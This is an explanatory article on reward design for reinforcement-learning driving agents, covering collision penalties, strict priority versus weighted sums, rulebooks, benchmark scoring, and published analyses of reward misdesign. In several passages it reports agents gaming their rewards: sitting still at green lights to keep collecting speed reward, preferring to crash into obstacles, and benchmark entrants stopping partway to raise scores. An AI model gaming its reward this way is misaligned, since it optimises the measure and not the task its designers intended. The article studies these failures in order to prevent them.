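# Putting Collision Avoidance First in the Rewards of Driving Agents: Methods, Effects and Objections

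## How a driving agent learns from competing rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that grades the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Researchers use the method to train programs that drive cars, mostly in simulation, where a crash harms no one. The designer writes only the reward function, the rule that produces the number at each moment. The agent learns from those numbers when to brake and how far to turn the wheel, so errors in the rule lead to bad driving.

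A reward rule for driving is hard to write because a car has several goals at once. It has to avoid collisions, arrive in reasonable time, obey the law and give its passengers a smooth ride. Many designers therefore rank the goals, with collision avoidance at or near the top, and choose rewards meant to match the ranking. Whether they do match depends on how the rewards add up over a whole drive.

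### One drive, step by step

Suppose, for example, that a simulated car has to drive 500 metres through a town. Ten times a second, the agent receives an observation, typically a camera image or a bird's-eye map, plus the car's speed and the next turn on the route. It responds with an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The simulator then advances the scene by a tenth of a second, the reward function computes a reward, and the cycle repeats. The whole drive is one episode, which ends when the car arrives or runs out of time, and in most designs also when it crashes.

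The agent's rule for choosing an action from an observation is its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it over millions of time steps; Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used 300 million. The quantity that training pushes upward is the return, the sum of the rewards over the drive. Later rewards usually count for less, because each one is multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

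return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward or penalty ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, so a 100-point collision penalty counts for about 37 points in the agent's current decision.

A crash often has causes several seconds old, so the agent needs some way of finding out which of its actions were good ones. Many methods train a value function for this purpose, an estimate of the return that the car can expect from its present situation onward. An action's advantage is the amount by which it turned out better than that estimate. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the simplest version:

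advantage = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present situation)

Suppose the value function estimates the car's future reward at 40 as it nears a pedestrian at the kerb. If the agent brakes, it earns nothing in that step and reaches a situation worth 45. The advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 45 − 40, or about 4.6, so training makes braking more likely in such situations. If the agent accelerates instead, it earns one point for the distance covered but reaches a situation worth 20. The advantage is then about −19, because the drop in expected future reward far outweighs the point for progress.

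Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most popular algorithms of this family, uses these advantages to adjust the policy and limits how much each round of updates can change it. Deep Q-networks, another family, estimate the return of each action and pick the one with the highest estimate.

All of these methods depend on exploration, which means the agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. It may pick at random from a range of actions to which the policy gives high probability, or add noise to the action it would otherwise take. At the start the policy is close to random and the car crashes constantly. The agent learns the penalty for a collision by having collisions, and it must sometimes reach its destination to learn that driving can get it there.

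### The usual reward terms

Reward functions for driving use terms from a fairly consistent set. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with virtual towns, traffic and weather. The last column of the table shows how many papers they list for each term.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | When it usually arrives | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
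| Collision | Hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or object | At the event | 72 |
| Speed | Staying near a desired speed | Every step | 59 |
| Lane position | Distance from the lane centre or planned path | Every step | 38 |
| Goal bonus | Reaching the destination | At the event | 26 |
| Steering | Large or abrupt steering commands | Every step | 21 |
| Progress | Distance covered towards the destination | Every step | 14 |
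| Leaving the road | Driving off the drivable surface | Every step off the road, or once | 9 |
| Traffic rules | Running red lights, ignoring stop signs | During or at the violation | 7 |
| Jerk | Rapid changes in acceleration or steering | Every step | 4 |

Collision penalties are the most common term on the list. Few terms cover traffic law or any aspect of comfort other than smooth steering. An earlier survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), names nine papers that leave out comfort altogether. Designers reward speed far more often than progress itself because they often use speed as a stand-in for progress. It is a poor stand-in, since a car driving fast in the wrong direction still earns the reward. The 2024 review recommends measuring distance along the route instead.

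The simplest collision term is a fixed negative number in the step where the car hits something and zero in every other step. It penalizes a scrape at walking pace as much as running down a pedestrian at speed. The size of the penalty also means little by itself, because terms that apply at every step accumulate. At ten steps a second, a speed reward of 0.1 per step adds up to 60 points in a minute, which outweighs a collision penalty of 50.

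Jaeger and colleagues saw the effect of such accumulation when they trained agents with a popular reward, given at every step for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car received the full reward at every step until the light changed. Some agents learned to stay still when the light turned green, because it would soon be red again and they would receive the full reward again. In many training runs the agents later stopped doing this, but the finished agents still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

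The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) is typical of how designers put the terms together. At every step the agent receives credit for the distance gained along the lane and for its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, and it loses points in proportion to its distance from the lane centre. A further term is zero until the drive ends, and then adds a bonus for completing the route or subtracts a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The reward is the sum of all four. Written generally, with a weight w for each goal, the weighted sum is

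r = w_safety·r_safety + w_progress·r_progress + w_comfort·r_comfort + w_rules·r_rules

The 2024 review cites thirteen papers that add the reward terms together and nine that tune weights by hand. These methods differ less than they seem to, because a designer who sets the collision term at −100 and the speed term at 0.1 has weighted them through the size of the numbers, even if the sum gives each term a weight of 1.

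### A van in the lane

The reward terms conflict even in ordinary traffic. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-lane street with a solid centre line and oncoming vehicles. If the car waits, it earns nothing for progress or speed. If it pulls out to pass, it earns rewards for both, but it loses points for crossing the line, leaving the lane centre and perhaps steering sharply, and it risks hitting an oncoming vehicle.

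A third option is to drive into the van, and a badly weighted sum of rewards can make this the best choice. Ignoring discounting, if the agent loses 0.1 points for each step it stands still, and a crash loses it 50 points and ends the episode, then waiting more than 500 steps, or 50 seconds, is worse than crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss this failure in their 2024 review, citing work by Knox and colleagues on an agent blocked by a static obstacle. In such a case the designer did penalise collisions, but the penalty was too small for the length of the wait.

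A large enough collision penalty makes ramming the van worse than any wait of realistic length. Overtaking is a harder case because a crash is possible but not certain. Suppose that pulling out at once, compared with waiting for a gap, gains 20 points for progress and speed and loses 4 for the line, the lane position and the steering, a net gain of 16. If a crash loses the agent 100 points in all, the expected weighted sum is higher for pulling out whenever the risk of a crash is below 16 per cent. A loss of 1,600 points lowers that limit to 1 per cent. No finite loss lowers it to zero, and doubling the reward for progress would more than double the risk that the agent accepts.

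### Large weights and strict priority

Giving collisions a large weight increases their penalty, but enough progress can still outweigh a small enough collision risk. Strict priority, also known as lexicographic order, rules out this trade-off. The agent compares its options on collision risk alone and considers progress only when the risks are equal, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when they share the first. If overtaking the van carries a collision risk of 2 in 1,000 and waiting carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the car waits, however late it is.

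When outcomes are certain, the two approaches can coincide. If the lower goals can never earn more than 500 points in a drive, a collision penalty above 500 means that a crash always loses more points than it could gain. When outcomes are uncertain, the approaches are no longer equivalent. Two options can differ in collision risk by an arbitrarily small amount, so the difference in their expected penalties can be small enough for the lower goals to outweigh it.

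Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) criticize both weighted sums and strict priority in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They rank five goals for a car at an urban junction: safety (no collisions, no leaving the road), then low risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. They argue that weighted sums let improvements in lower-ranked goals make up for violations of higher-ranked ones. But strict priority is brittle when the agent works with noisy estimates of future return, as it always does in practice. Two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the top goal alone settles nearly every decision. The car may give up substantial progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and end up not moving at all.

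This is a serious objection, since few options carry less collision risk than staying parked. Workable versions of strict priority therefore need a margin within which two options count as equally safe, and someone has to choose that margin. Some versions also loosen the order. For instance, a rulebook can leave certain rules unranked against each other. Strict ordering has remained rare. The 2024 review found one example, a deep Q-network by Li and Czarnecki with a hand-set threshold for each goal.

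### Two scores for finished drives

Researchers compare agents trained with different rewards by grading their completed drives with a separate score. Most results on this subject use one or both of two scores, which give collisions different weights.

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a collision with a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.50, one with another vehicle by 0.60, and a red-light violation by 0.70. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles on the way scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36. In March 2025 CARLA replaced the formula because entrants had found that they could score higher by deliberately stopping partway: driving on put more of the score at risk than it could add. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria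 for the Leaderboard 2.1* set the factor at

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

with coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle and 0.40 for a red light. The same drive now scores about 42, and results from the two versions are not comparable. Jaeger and colleagues used version 2.0. Neither version puts collision avoidance strictly first. A car that completes the route and hits one vehicle scores about 60 under both, while a car that drives faultlessly and stops halfway scores 50 at most.

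The nuPlan benchmark starts from recorded human driving in four cities and tests an agent in scenes of up to 15 seconds. Its closed-loop score comes from tests in which the agent's own decisions move the car. According to Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the benchmark's official documentation, a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Collisions count only if proper planning should have prevented them, so the car loses no points when another vehicle hits it from behind. A scene also scores zero if the car leaves the drivable area, drives more than six metres against the traffic, or covers less than 20 per cent of the distance that the human driver covered. This last rule stops an agent from protecting its score by standing still.

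The score for a scene that passes these tests is a weighted average. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) lists the weights as 5 for keeping a minimum time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for respecting the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A drive that fails on comfort but is otherwise perfect scores 14/16, or 87.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements (non-reactive traffic) or follow a simple model that responds to the car (reactive traffic). Jaeger and colleagues report their nuPlan results on Val14, a standard selection of 1,118 scenes that Dauner and colleagues assembled.

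## From a ranking of goals to a set of weights

A designer who ranks collision avoidance above lane keeping, and lane keeping above comfort, still has to turn that ranking into a reward function that gives the agent a number at every time step. This means stating the ranking precisely enough to settle a conflict such as the van in the lane, and then converting it into weights. Engineers worked out the first part for planners, which are programs that compare possible paths for a car and pick one, before anyone used the result to train an agent.

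### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its cars. Their basic unit is the rule, a function that takes a complete outcome (the movements of the car and everyone around it) and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations.

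They advise against rules that only record pass or fail. If a speed rule returns 1 if the car ever exceeds 45 km/h, a car that has to speed for a moment gains nothing by slowing down again. Measuring the time spent above the limit keeps the violation short. They suggest measuring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

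A rulebook is a finite set of such rules together with an order of priority. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule can have priority over another, the two can be equivalent, or they can be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook leaves their relative priority open. Censi and colleagues let designers merge equivalent rules into a single rule by adding them with positive weights, but not rules of different rank.

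One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. When every rule ranks above or below every other, this test amounts to strict priority.

Censi and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a car that meets an obstacle and has four options. It can stay blocked behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside its lane, cross the lane boundary to leave more room, or cross it on a longer path. The top rule is not to stay blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. Lane keeping and clearance from obstacles come between them, unranked against each other. This rulebook eliminates staying blocked and the longer crossing, but it doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross the boundary. The car squeezes past if a designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crosses if the designer ranks clearance higher.

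Censi and colleagues leave the gaps deliberately. They would like national regulation to set the important priorities, after public debate, and developers to fill in the rest. Developers can always do so, because any rulebook can be made into a complete ranking without reversing a preference it already contained. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) uses this result.

Changing how rules are ranked can drastically change a car's behaviour. In one of nuTonomy's experiments, the planner of a Renault Zoe travelling at 9.5 m/s received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving towards it. The researchers limited the car's braking so that it could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and measured them by impact speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more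 room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane, even though this meant a faster impact with the vehicle driving the wrong way.

### Multiplying down the ranking

A planner can use a ranking directly because it has finished candidate paths to compare, but a learning agent needs numerical rewards. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues recommended rulebooks for reward design because priorities would replace weights set by hand. They also criticised fixed weights because the best weights for one manoeuvre may be wrong for another, and they found that none of the reward functions they reviewed adapted to the driving context.

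Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, built a reward that addresses both complaints. Each rank j has a coefficient ρ between 0 and 1. The weight of a rule is the product of all the coefficients from the top rank down to its own:

reward for a rule at rank j = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρⱼ) × violation × scaling factor

The violation is −1 if the planned path breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Since no coefficient exceeds 1, the product never increases from a higher rank to a lower one. In the experiments, avoiding collisions had rank 1 with a coefficient of 1, while staying in the lane and staying on the road shared rank 2 with a coefficient of 0.1.

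These values apply only when the car approaches an obstacle; otherwise, all coefficients are 1. The penalty for crossing a solid line is therefore a tenth as large in front of a blocked lane as on a clear road, which imitates an exception in German traffic law. The simulator signals when an obstacle is near, so a real car would need another way to detect this.

Bogdoll and colleagues tested the scheme in CARLA on 80-metre routes with an object blocking the lane. The task was too hard for agents that output steering and acceleration directly, and the rulebook made no clear difference to them. Agents that chose short paths for a separate controller to follow did better, and adding the rulebook improved their results further. They still did not complete every route, mostly because they returned to their lane too early. The result is encouraging, but it covers one kind of obstacle scene and three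 rules.

The scheme also needs numbers that the ranking does not supply. The penalty for leaving the lane grows with the distance driven outside it, while the collision penalty does not. If both scaling factors were 1 and the distance were in metres, driving ten metres in the wrong lane would incur the same penalty as a collision. The designer has to choose scaling factors that prevent this. Bogdoll and colleagues set the rewards for arrival and speed in "a small set of experiments".

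### Weights that shrink by a constant factor

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, adapted this method into a complete reward for crossing junctions that have no traffic lights. They first scale each reward or penalty to a size between 0 and 1, because a weight of 1 on progress in metres can't be compared with a weight of 1 on steering in degrees. For progress, they divide the distance covered in a step by the distance the car would cover at its top speed of 6 m/s, so a car travelling at 4 m/s earns 0.67. For comfort, they average acceleration, steering rate and jerk, each as a fraction of its maximum.

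They then sort the terms into levels. The weight of level i is

wᵢ = β^(i−1), with β = 0.25

so each level counts for a quarter of the one above. Traffic rules and the events that end a drive stand outside this formula.

| Level | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal events | Collision, leaving the road, arrival | 50 |
| L0 | Traffic rules, such as speed limits and red lights | 1 |
| L1 | Progress along the route | 1 |
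| L1* | Driving risk, a penalty for dangerous proximity to others | 1 |
| L2 | Driving style: desired speed and lane centre | 0.25 |
| L3 | Comfort | 0.0625 |

In an ordinary step, the reward is the weighted sum of levels L0 to L3. Suppose the car drives at its desired speed of 4 m/s, a tenth of a lane width from the centre, with a risk penalty of 0.2 and a comfort penalty of 0.1. Progress adds 0.67 to the reward and risk subtracts 0.2. The lane offset has a weight of 0.5 within its level, so it subtracts 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.013. Comfort subtracts about 0.006, which leaves a total of roughly 0.45.

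When a terminal event occurs, it alone determines the reward. The car loses 50 points for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on its speed at impact. It gains 50 for arriving, or 25 if it finishes too far from the lane centre. There is no penalty for running out of time, because the car may have good reason to wait at a junction.

Rulebooks for planners often put progress at the bottom, as nuTonomy's obstacle example did by making path length the lowest rule. Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this because an agent with too little reward for progress may learn to stay where it is. In their scheme, progress would have a weight of 0.25³, or about 0.016, if it were placed one level below comfort. A car driving at 4 m/s would then earn about 0.01 points per step, and a risk penalty at 1 per cent of its maximum would cancel that. Only the term for desired speed, which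 deducts 0.125 points per step when the car is stationary, would still give it much reason to move.

Progress therefore shares the top weight with driving risk. A rulebook allows terms of equal rank to be added, but half a point of extra progress then fully offsets half a point of extra risk. As long as nothing ends the drive, this reward does not put safety above progress. Collision avoidance gets its priority from the terminal weight of 50, which Abouelazm and colleagues tuned empirically rather than deriving it from β.

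Traffic rules are another exception. They rank one level above progress, and the formula would give them a weight of 4. But the actual reward subtracts 1 point for each step in violation, the same amount that a car at top speed gains per step for progress.

### When the sum agrees with the ranking

Take three levels with weights 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and two possible actions, A and B. Suppose that A is better on the top level by an amount d. On each of the two lower levels, B can be better by at most 1, since every term lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

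score of A − score of B ≥ d − 0.25 − 0.0625 = d − 0.3125

If d is larger than 0.3125, A wins regardless of the lower levels, but if d is smaller, B can win. For example, when d is 0.2, a full point on the second level and half a point on the third give B 0.28 points, which is more than A's lead of 0.2. Similarly, comfort can outweigh any second-level difference smaller than 0.0625/0.25, or a quarter of the scale.

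The weighted sum thus preserves the ranking only for violations above a minimum size. The limit of 0.3125 is a worst case, because lower-ranked terms seldom vary across their whole range. Braking at 2 m/s², a quarter of the maximum that Abouelazm and colleagues use, changes the acceleration term's contribution to the reward by only about 0.005 points.

If every rule is pass or fail, the problem disappears, because two actions then differ on a rule by either 0 or 1, and 1 is more than 0.3125. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for planners in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*. They rank paths by which rules they satisfy, so three rules give eight ranks, from satisfying all three down to satisfying none. A weighted sum reproduces this ranking for any number of rules if each rule weighs more than twice as much as the next.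 This works because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than 1, so the lower rules together cannot match the one above them. Veer and colleagues used a factor of 2.01. A β of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of 4, well above 2.

Pass-or-fail rules, however, ignore how badly a path breaks a rule, a serious drawback that led Censi and colleagues to prefer graded rules. Suppose two paths end in a collision, one at 50 km/h after gentle braking and the other at 10 km/h after hard braking. Both fail the collision rule, so if comfort is the next rule, the faster crash ranks higher because the ride was smoother. Veer and colleagues add a small term for the average degree to which a path satisfies its rules, but it decides only between paths of the same rank, so it cannot correct this. With a plain weighted sum, a designer can guarantee the order of the rules or account for severity, but not both.

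Lowering β is a partial way out. The following table applies the calculation above to other values.

| β | Second-level weight | Third-level weight | Top-level loss that lower levels can never outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | above 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | above 0.3125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | above 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | above 0.0525 |

A β of 0.05 preserves the ranking even for fairly small violations, but comfort then counts for only a quarter of one per cent as much as progress. Returns vary from drive to drive with the traffic, so an agent will struggle to detect such a small effect. Adding levels shrinks the lowest weight further, to about 0.000006 with five levels and the same β.

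A second limit remains whatever the value of β. The calculation compares two actions within a single step, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole drive. Suppose a top-level violation of the full size, 1 point, lasts one step and secures the greatest possible advantage on both lower levels for the next four. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses 1 point and gains 4 × 0.3125 = 1.25, so the violation increases its total reward even though the weights preserve the ranking at every step. To preserve the ranking over the whole drive, a designer would have to know how long the lower-level gains can last.

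### Ranking compared with search

The usual alternative to deriving weights is to try them out. A grid search does this systematically by training an agent for every combination of candidate values. With five weights and five values for each, this takes 5⁵, or 3,125, training runs. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so one weight can stay fixed, which leaves 625 runs. Results also vary with the random seed, and training three times for each combination brings the total to 1,875 runs. At the 300 million steps per run that Jaeger and colleagues used, that is more than 560 billion simulated steps.

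If the ranking determines all the weights except β and the terminal weight, the same grid needs 25 combinations, or 75 runs with repeats. This is far fewer than the full grid needs, but few designers carry out that full search. Most change a few numbers, train again and look at the result, as did all eight author teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied the effects of this habit. Of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Their experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination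 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again, the two rankings were almost unrelated, which shows that the quality of a reward function doesn't depend only on the task. The correlation between rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for two different learning rates. A smaller comparison, with 107 reward functions, gave −0.04 between PPO and a variant of the deep Q-network. Numbers that a designer finds by trial therefore suit one algorithm with one set of settings, and there is little reason to expect them, or a tuned β, to work after a change.

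The researchers also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward for this task within an hour. Of these, 53 per cent submitted a function under which the best possible policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Twenty-two people had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of those 22 had tried but not submitted a function that did far better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

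The most common source of error was assigning numbers to the four states according to how good each one seemed, which 83 per cent of the participants did. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This ranking is reasonable as a list of preferences, but as a reward function it teaches the agent to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 points at every step, instead of making the trip to the food. Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

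Deriving weights from a ranking of driving goals can lead to the same error, because the ranking reflects how bad a violation is but not how many steps of lesser rewards the agent might gain by committing it. The study is limited because it used a single toy task with an undisputed measure of success. Driving has more goals and no such measure, which probably makes the error harder to notice.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that exact weights can matter much less. Its planner generates 128 candidate four-second paths, predicts how the other vehicles would respond, and chooses the path with the best score. Varying the weights for collisions, distance to other vehicles, progress and comfort hardly changed the results on a set of especially difficult nuPlan scenes. Removing whole terms made the results noticeably worse, and removing the progress term did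 the most damage. On a separate set of lane changes in traffic, removing the collision terms hurt more than it had on the first set. Whether the planner updated its own car before or after the other vehicles also mattered far more than the weights did.

The planner's scoring function helps to explain this. A collision costs 1.5 points, while progress can earn at most about 0.26 and comfort 0.15. The collision penalty is thus several times larger than everything the car could gain, and it stays larger under moderate changes to the weights. Distelzweig and colleagues stayed within what they call "reasonable ratios" and never gave comfort more weight than progress, so their tests assumed a rough ranking. The candidate paths were also built to stay on the road and within the speed limit, so the weights had less influence on the car's behavior.

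The planner also does not learn from its score, so a changed weight affects its behaviour only when a different candidate ranks first. In reinforcement learning, a changed weight alters what the agent experiences from the first crashes onward, and small differences can grow during training. The result supports getting the order roughly right and including every important term, but it is weak evidence that a learning agent would tolerate the same changes.

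### Weights from human driving and from passengers

Designers can also infer weights from recordings of human driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm searches for weights under which the recorded driving scores better than the alternatives the driver could have chosen. If drivers regularly slow down well before a bend, for instance, the inferred weight on comfort goes up. Some versions infer the whole reward instead of weights for terms a designer has listed.

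Abouelazm and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that learning weights from recorded driving takes a lot of computing power and varied recordings if the weights are to hold in new situations. Collision avoidance is a further problem because ordinary drivers rarely crash. Their recordings show how much distance people keep, but contain little information about how many minutes of delay should count as much as one collision. To avoid this problem, Censi and colleagues propose learning quantities such as the preferred clearance from local driving data and ranking the safety rules above them in the rulebook, where no amount of data could override those rules.

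Other researchers leave part of the weighting to the passenger. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one policy that takes four weights as an input, for speed, comfort, fuel efficiency and aggressiveness. They drew new weights at random for every training drive, a technique called reward conditioning, so the agent learned to drive under each mixture. A passenger can then change the driving style without retraining. In CARLA, a higher weight on speed made the car faster, and a higher weight on comfort reduced jerk.

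Passengers cannot adjust the core reward, which covers collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane markings, following the route and keeping an appropriate speed. They therefore cannot turn down the collision penalty, but the penalty does not have strict priority, because the agent learns from the core reward and the style rewards together. An aggressive setting adds reward for hard acceleration and fast turns while the collision penalty stays the same. Surmann and colleagues report collision rates averaged over all the settings, so it is unclear whether the aggressive ones caused more crashes. The agents were unreliable overall, completing 57 per cent of the route on average.

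### What remains to tune

Ranking reduces the number of choices and makes them easier to discuss. A regulator or a passenger can sensibly judge whether lane keeping should come before comfort, but can hardly judge whether the weight on lane keeping should be 0.25 or 0.4. An engineer can also add a new goal to the ranking without retuning every other weight by hand, although the weights of the goals below it will shrink.

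Even so, the parameter table in *Balancing Progress and Safety* has 21 entries. Many describe safe distances and braking, and the researchers chose these to closely match an existing safety model. The table also includes β, the terminal weight, and four entries that divide the weight within a level, for example between desired speed and lane position. The ranking doesn't help set these four, because it treats all terms within a level as equal.

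Putting the terms on a common scale also weights them implicitly. Progress counts as a fraction of the distance the car could cover at 6 m/s. If the designer had set the top speed to 12 m/s, the same movement would earn half as much, as if the weight on progress had been halved. Comfort depends in the same way on the maximum acceleration and jerk. Normalising the terms before weighting them lets the designer see these choices in one place, but the designer still has to make them.

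β affects the balance between progress, driving style and comfort. The balance between collisions and progress depends on the terminal weight and not on β, since progress has a weight of 1 whatever β is. At 4 m/s, a crash reduces the agent's reward by about 42 points, as much as the agent receives for progress in 62 steps at that speed. With a terminal weight of 500, the penalty would equal the progress reward from more than 600 steps, but the ranking of the goals would be the same.

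## What a collision penalty of a given size permits

A designer can judge a collision penalty more easily by converting it into other quantities. One is how long the car can wait behind an obstacle before crashing into it would give a higher total reward. Another is how often the car can crash before staying parked would give a higher total reward. Both require comparing whole drives instead of single steps, and a penalty that looks large in one step is often small enough over a whole drive that the car still scores higher by accepting collisions.

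### Waiting behind an obstacle

An agent that loses points while it waits, like the one behind the delivery van, may lose fewer by driving into the obstacle. Suppose it loses 0.1 points per step of waiting and 5 points for a crash. A wait of more than 50 steps, or five seconds, then loses more points than a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues point out in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that a human driver would go on waiting.

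Discounting changes the result, because points lost later count for less. With γ at 0.99, a wait of n steps costs

0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The discounted total penalty for waiting reaches 5 after 69 steps, compared with 50 steps without discounting. It never reaches 10, so a collision penalty of 10 or more makes crashing worse than waiting forever. With γ at 0.999, the collision penalty would have to be 100.

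In most designs a crash also ends the drive, so the agent loses whatever it could still have earned. Suppose the obstacle will eventually move and the rest of the route is worth 30 points. Without discounting, waiting n steps returns 30 − 0.1n and crashing returns −5, so waiting is better for up to 350 steps, or 35 seconds. With γ at 0.99, the limit falls to 207 steps, because the 30 points count for less the later they arrive. Discounting therefore lowers the limit here, although it raises it when there is nothing to earn beyond the obstacle.

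Ending the drive after a crash deters crashes only if the agent would have earned reward by driving on. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), no term of the reward function is ever positive, so a crash that ended the drive would forfeit nothing. The car loses 36,500 points for a crash at its top speed of 6 m/s, but only about 500 for one at almost no speed. It also loses 4 points for each step it stands still. Ignoring discounting, it therefore loses more points by waiting for more than 125 steps than by colliding gently.

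### Crashing halfway or staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023), is the best-known examination of collision penalties. The team collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so the team got the missing details from the researchers behind the other nine.

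They estimated the return of three drives under nine of the ten reward functions. They had to leave out the tenth because collisions were impossible in its task. In the first drive, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it drives faultlessly until it crashes halfway, and in the third, it never leaves its parking place. The table shows their estimates.

| Task and year | Collision penalty | Success | Crash halfway | Parked |
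|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, 2017 | at most 0.00002 | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Town driving, 2018 | 100 | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Racing game, 2018 | none | 1,065,960 | 532,980 | 0 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 1,225 | 602 | −50 |
| Motorway, 2019 | 10 | 1,358 | 674 | 0 |
| Town driving, 2020 | 50 | 550 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Town driving, 2020 | 1 | 1,200 | 599 | 25 |
| Junction, 2018 | 10 | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
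| Among pedestrians, 2019 | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −31 | −2,342 | −120 |

Knox and colleagues assumed that people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return to the drive that ends in a crash than to staying parked. The researchers did not calculate returns for the remaining publications, but after inspecting them, they expected a similar proportion to have the same fault.

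In the 2018 town-driving task, for example, the penalty for hitting another vehicle is 100 points. The agent earns one point per step for every km/h of speed, so at 60 km/h it recovers those points in less than two steps. By the halfway point of a one-kilometre route, it has earned 18,000 points. The crash and a second spent in the opposite lane together subtract only 1,100.

In the first of the two 2020 tasks, the parked car scores badly for a different reason. It loses points at every step for not moving at the desired speed, and it loses another 50 when time runs out, the same as the penalty for a crash.

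For these figures, Knox and colleagues set the route at one kilometre where they could not establish its length, and assumed that the car collected no avoidable penalties before the crash. One of the seven reward functions comes from a racing video game, and they say that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, because they wanted to assess each reward function as a definition of the task. Discounting would hardly have helped the reward functions that failed, because with γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds into a drive counts for only 5 per cent of its penalty when the car sets off.

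### The indifference point

Only the junction task and the task among pedestrians gave the parked car a higher return than the crashing one. That is a low bar, because in practice the choice is between parking and a drive that will probably go well. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the success rate p at which the two have the same expected return:

return when parked = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

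This success rate is the indifference point. Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked only if the agent succeeds more often than this.

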